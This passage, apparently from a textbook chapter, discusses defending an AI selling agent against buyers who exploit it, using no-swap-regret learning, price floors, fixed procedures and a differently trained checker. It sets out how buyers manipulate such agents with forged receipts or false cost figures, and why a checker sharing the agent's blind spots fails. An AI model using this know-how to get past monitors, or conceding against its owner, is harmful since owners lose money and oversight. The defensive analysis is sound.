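A developer may not need a manipulator to make a selling agent harder to exploit. An attacker trained to maximise its own gain would look for low prices, as a real buyer does, whereas one told to minimise the shop's profit might never buy anything.

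### Learning rules that limit steering

If the agent keeps learning after deployment, a no-swap-regret rule limits how far a counterpart can steer it. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a standard way of building such a rule in 2007. An agent with $m$ actions runs $m$ copies of an ordinary no-regret learner, one responsible for each action. In every round, copy $i$ recommends a mixture of actions $q_i$, and the agent plays the mixture $p$ that satisfies

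$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\,q_i.$$

Each copy then learns from the result, with copy $i$ weighting the round by $p_i$, the probability of action $i$. Copy $i$ therefore learns whether the agent should have done something else in the rounds when it played action $i$.

In the Left, Mid and Right game, the counterpart planned to play Top for 500 rounds and then switch to Bottom. Under the new rule, the copy for Right gives the first 500 rounds almost no weight, because the agent was playing Left during them. After the switch, Mid earns 1 more than Right in every round, so that copy soon recommends Mid. In a long game, this limits the counterpart's average payoff to about zero per round.

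This protection takes more rounds to work when the agent has more actions. For an agent with $m$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average swap regret after $T$ rounds is at most about $\sqrt{m\log m/T}$, leaving out constant factors. After 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.02 for three actions but 0.83 for a thousand, which is hardly a guarantee. An agent that negotiates in ordinary language has far more than a thousand possible replies.

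The rule measures regret on the training objective, so it can't protect the owner from an error in that objective. For example, the seller with a cost of 4 and a bonus of 1.50 has no swap regret when it learns to accept a fixed offer of 2.51, but its owner loses 1.49 a unit. Even with the right objective, the seller would learn to accept a fixed offer of 4.01. The rule limits the buyer to what it could get by committing to a price, which in bargaining can be nearly all the gains from trade.

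### Limiting what the agent may concede

An owner can take some decisions away from the agent. A price floor of 4 stops the seller with the bonus from selling at a loss, whatever the buyer says or the seller has learned. The buyer's search for the lowest acceptable price now ends at 4 instead of 2.50.

A floor at cost prevents losses but leaves the owner no profit from buyers who bargain down to it. Suppose buyers' values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 8, and every buyer learns to pay exactly the floor $f$. The owner's average profit per buyer is then

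$$\frac{(f-4)(8-f)}{4},$$

which is 0 at a floor of 4, 0.75 at 5 and 1 at 6, and falls back to 0.75 at 7. The best floor is therefore 6, although it turns away half the buyers.

A price floor also does not limit other concessions. If the seller can still give refunds, store credit or free items, a buyer can pay 6 and then ask for 3 back. The limit has to cover the total value of everything the agent gives a customer, and apply per customer rather than per account, or a buyer will open several accounts to get around it. The agent should also not control the figures used to set the limit, because a buyer who can persuade it to record a false cost can lower the floor.

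Fixed procedures deal with false claims in a similar way. If a refund requires a matching record in the payment system, showing the agent a forged receipt won't work. However, the agent will sometimes refuse an honest customer whose record is missing.

For decisions that no simple rule covers, the owner can have another system check the agent's work. Suppose that the agent accepts a bad request with probability $a$, that the checker misses it with probability $b$, and that their errors have correlation $\rho$. Both fail with probability

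$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

When each fails on a tenth of the tricks that buyers might try, the result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation of errors | Tricks that fool both | Average tries before one works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.44 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |

The middle row uses the correlation that Gupta and Joshi's results imply for language models used as judges. In the bottom row the checker adds nothing, because the same tricks fool both it and the agent. This helps explain why Project Vend's supervising agent, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, approved so many of the shopkeeper's concessions. Even a small overlap in what fools the agent and the checker matters, because a buyer who finds a trick that gets past both can keep using it.

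Using a different type of network is not enough to make the errors independent. In the Go experiments, the vision transformer had trained only on its own games, but the original ring attacker, which had never played it before, still won 2.5 percent of their games. A checker should therefore also differ from the agent in its training data and objective. The shop owner could train the checker on profit alone and show it the accounts but not the conversation. Hiding the conversation would also keep the customer from persuading the checker directly.

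### Matching the defence to the cause

| Defence | Effect on a wrong objective | Other causes of loss it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the reward | Repairs it, unless another bias takes over | None |
| Discounting uncertain rewards | Limits errors that raters or networks disagree about | Unfamiliar situations |
| Minimax play | Limits the damage from small errors in payoffs | Predictability |
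| Training against attackers | None, but may reveal the error | Weaknesses that the attackers find |
| No-swap-regret learning | None | Slow reaction to a counterpart's change of play |
| Floors, budgets and fixed procedures | Limit the loss | Any cause, for the concessions they cover |
| A differently trained checker | Blocks some of the resulting mistakes | Mistakes that the checker doesn't share |

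An owner who doesn't know why an agent loses money can start with a floor, since it works whatever the cause. But a floor can hide a wrong objective. The seller with the bonus stops losing money once its owner sets a floor of 4, yet it would still accept 2.50 if it could, and it will sell at a loss again if the owner removes the floor or lets it make a new kind of concession. The owner can look for the error by recording every sale the floor blocks. A capable seller that maximises profit and knows its costs would not attempt to sell below them, so repeated attempts suggest that its objective, cost figures or reasoning is wrong. If the attempts continue after the owner gives it the right figures and more time to reason, the owner should suspect the objective.
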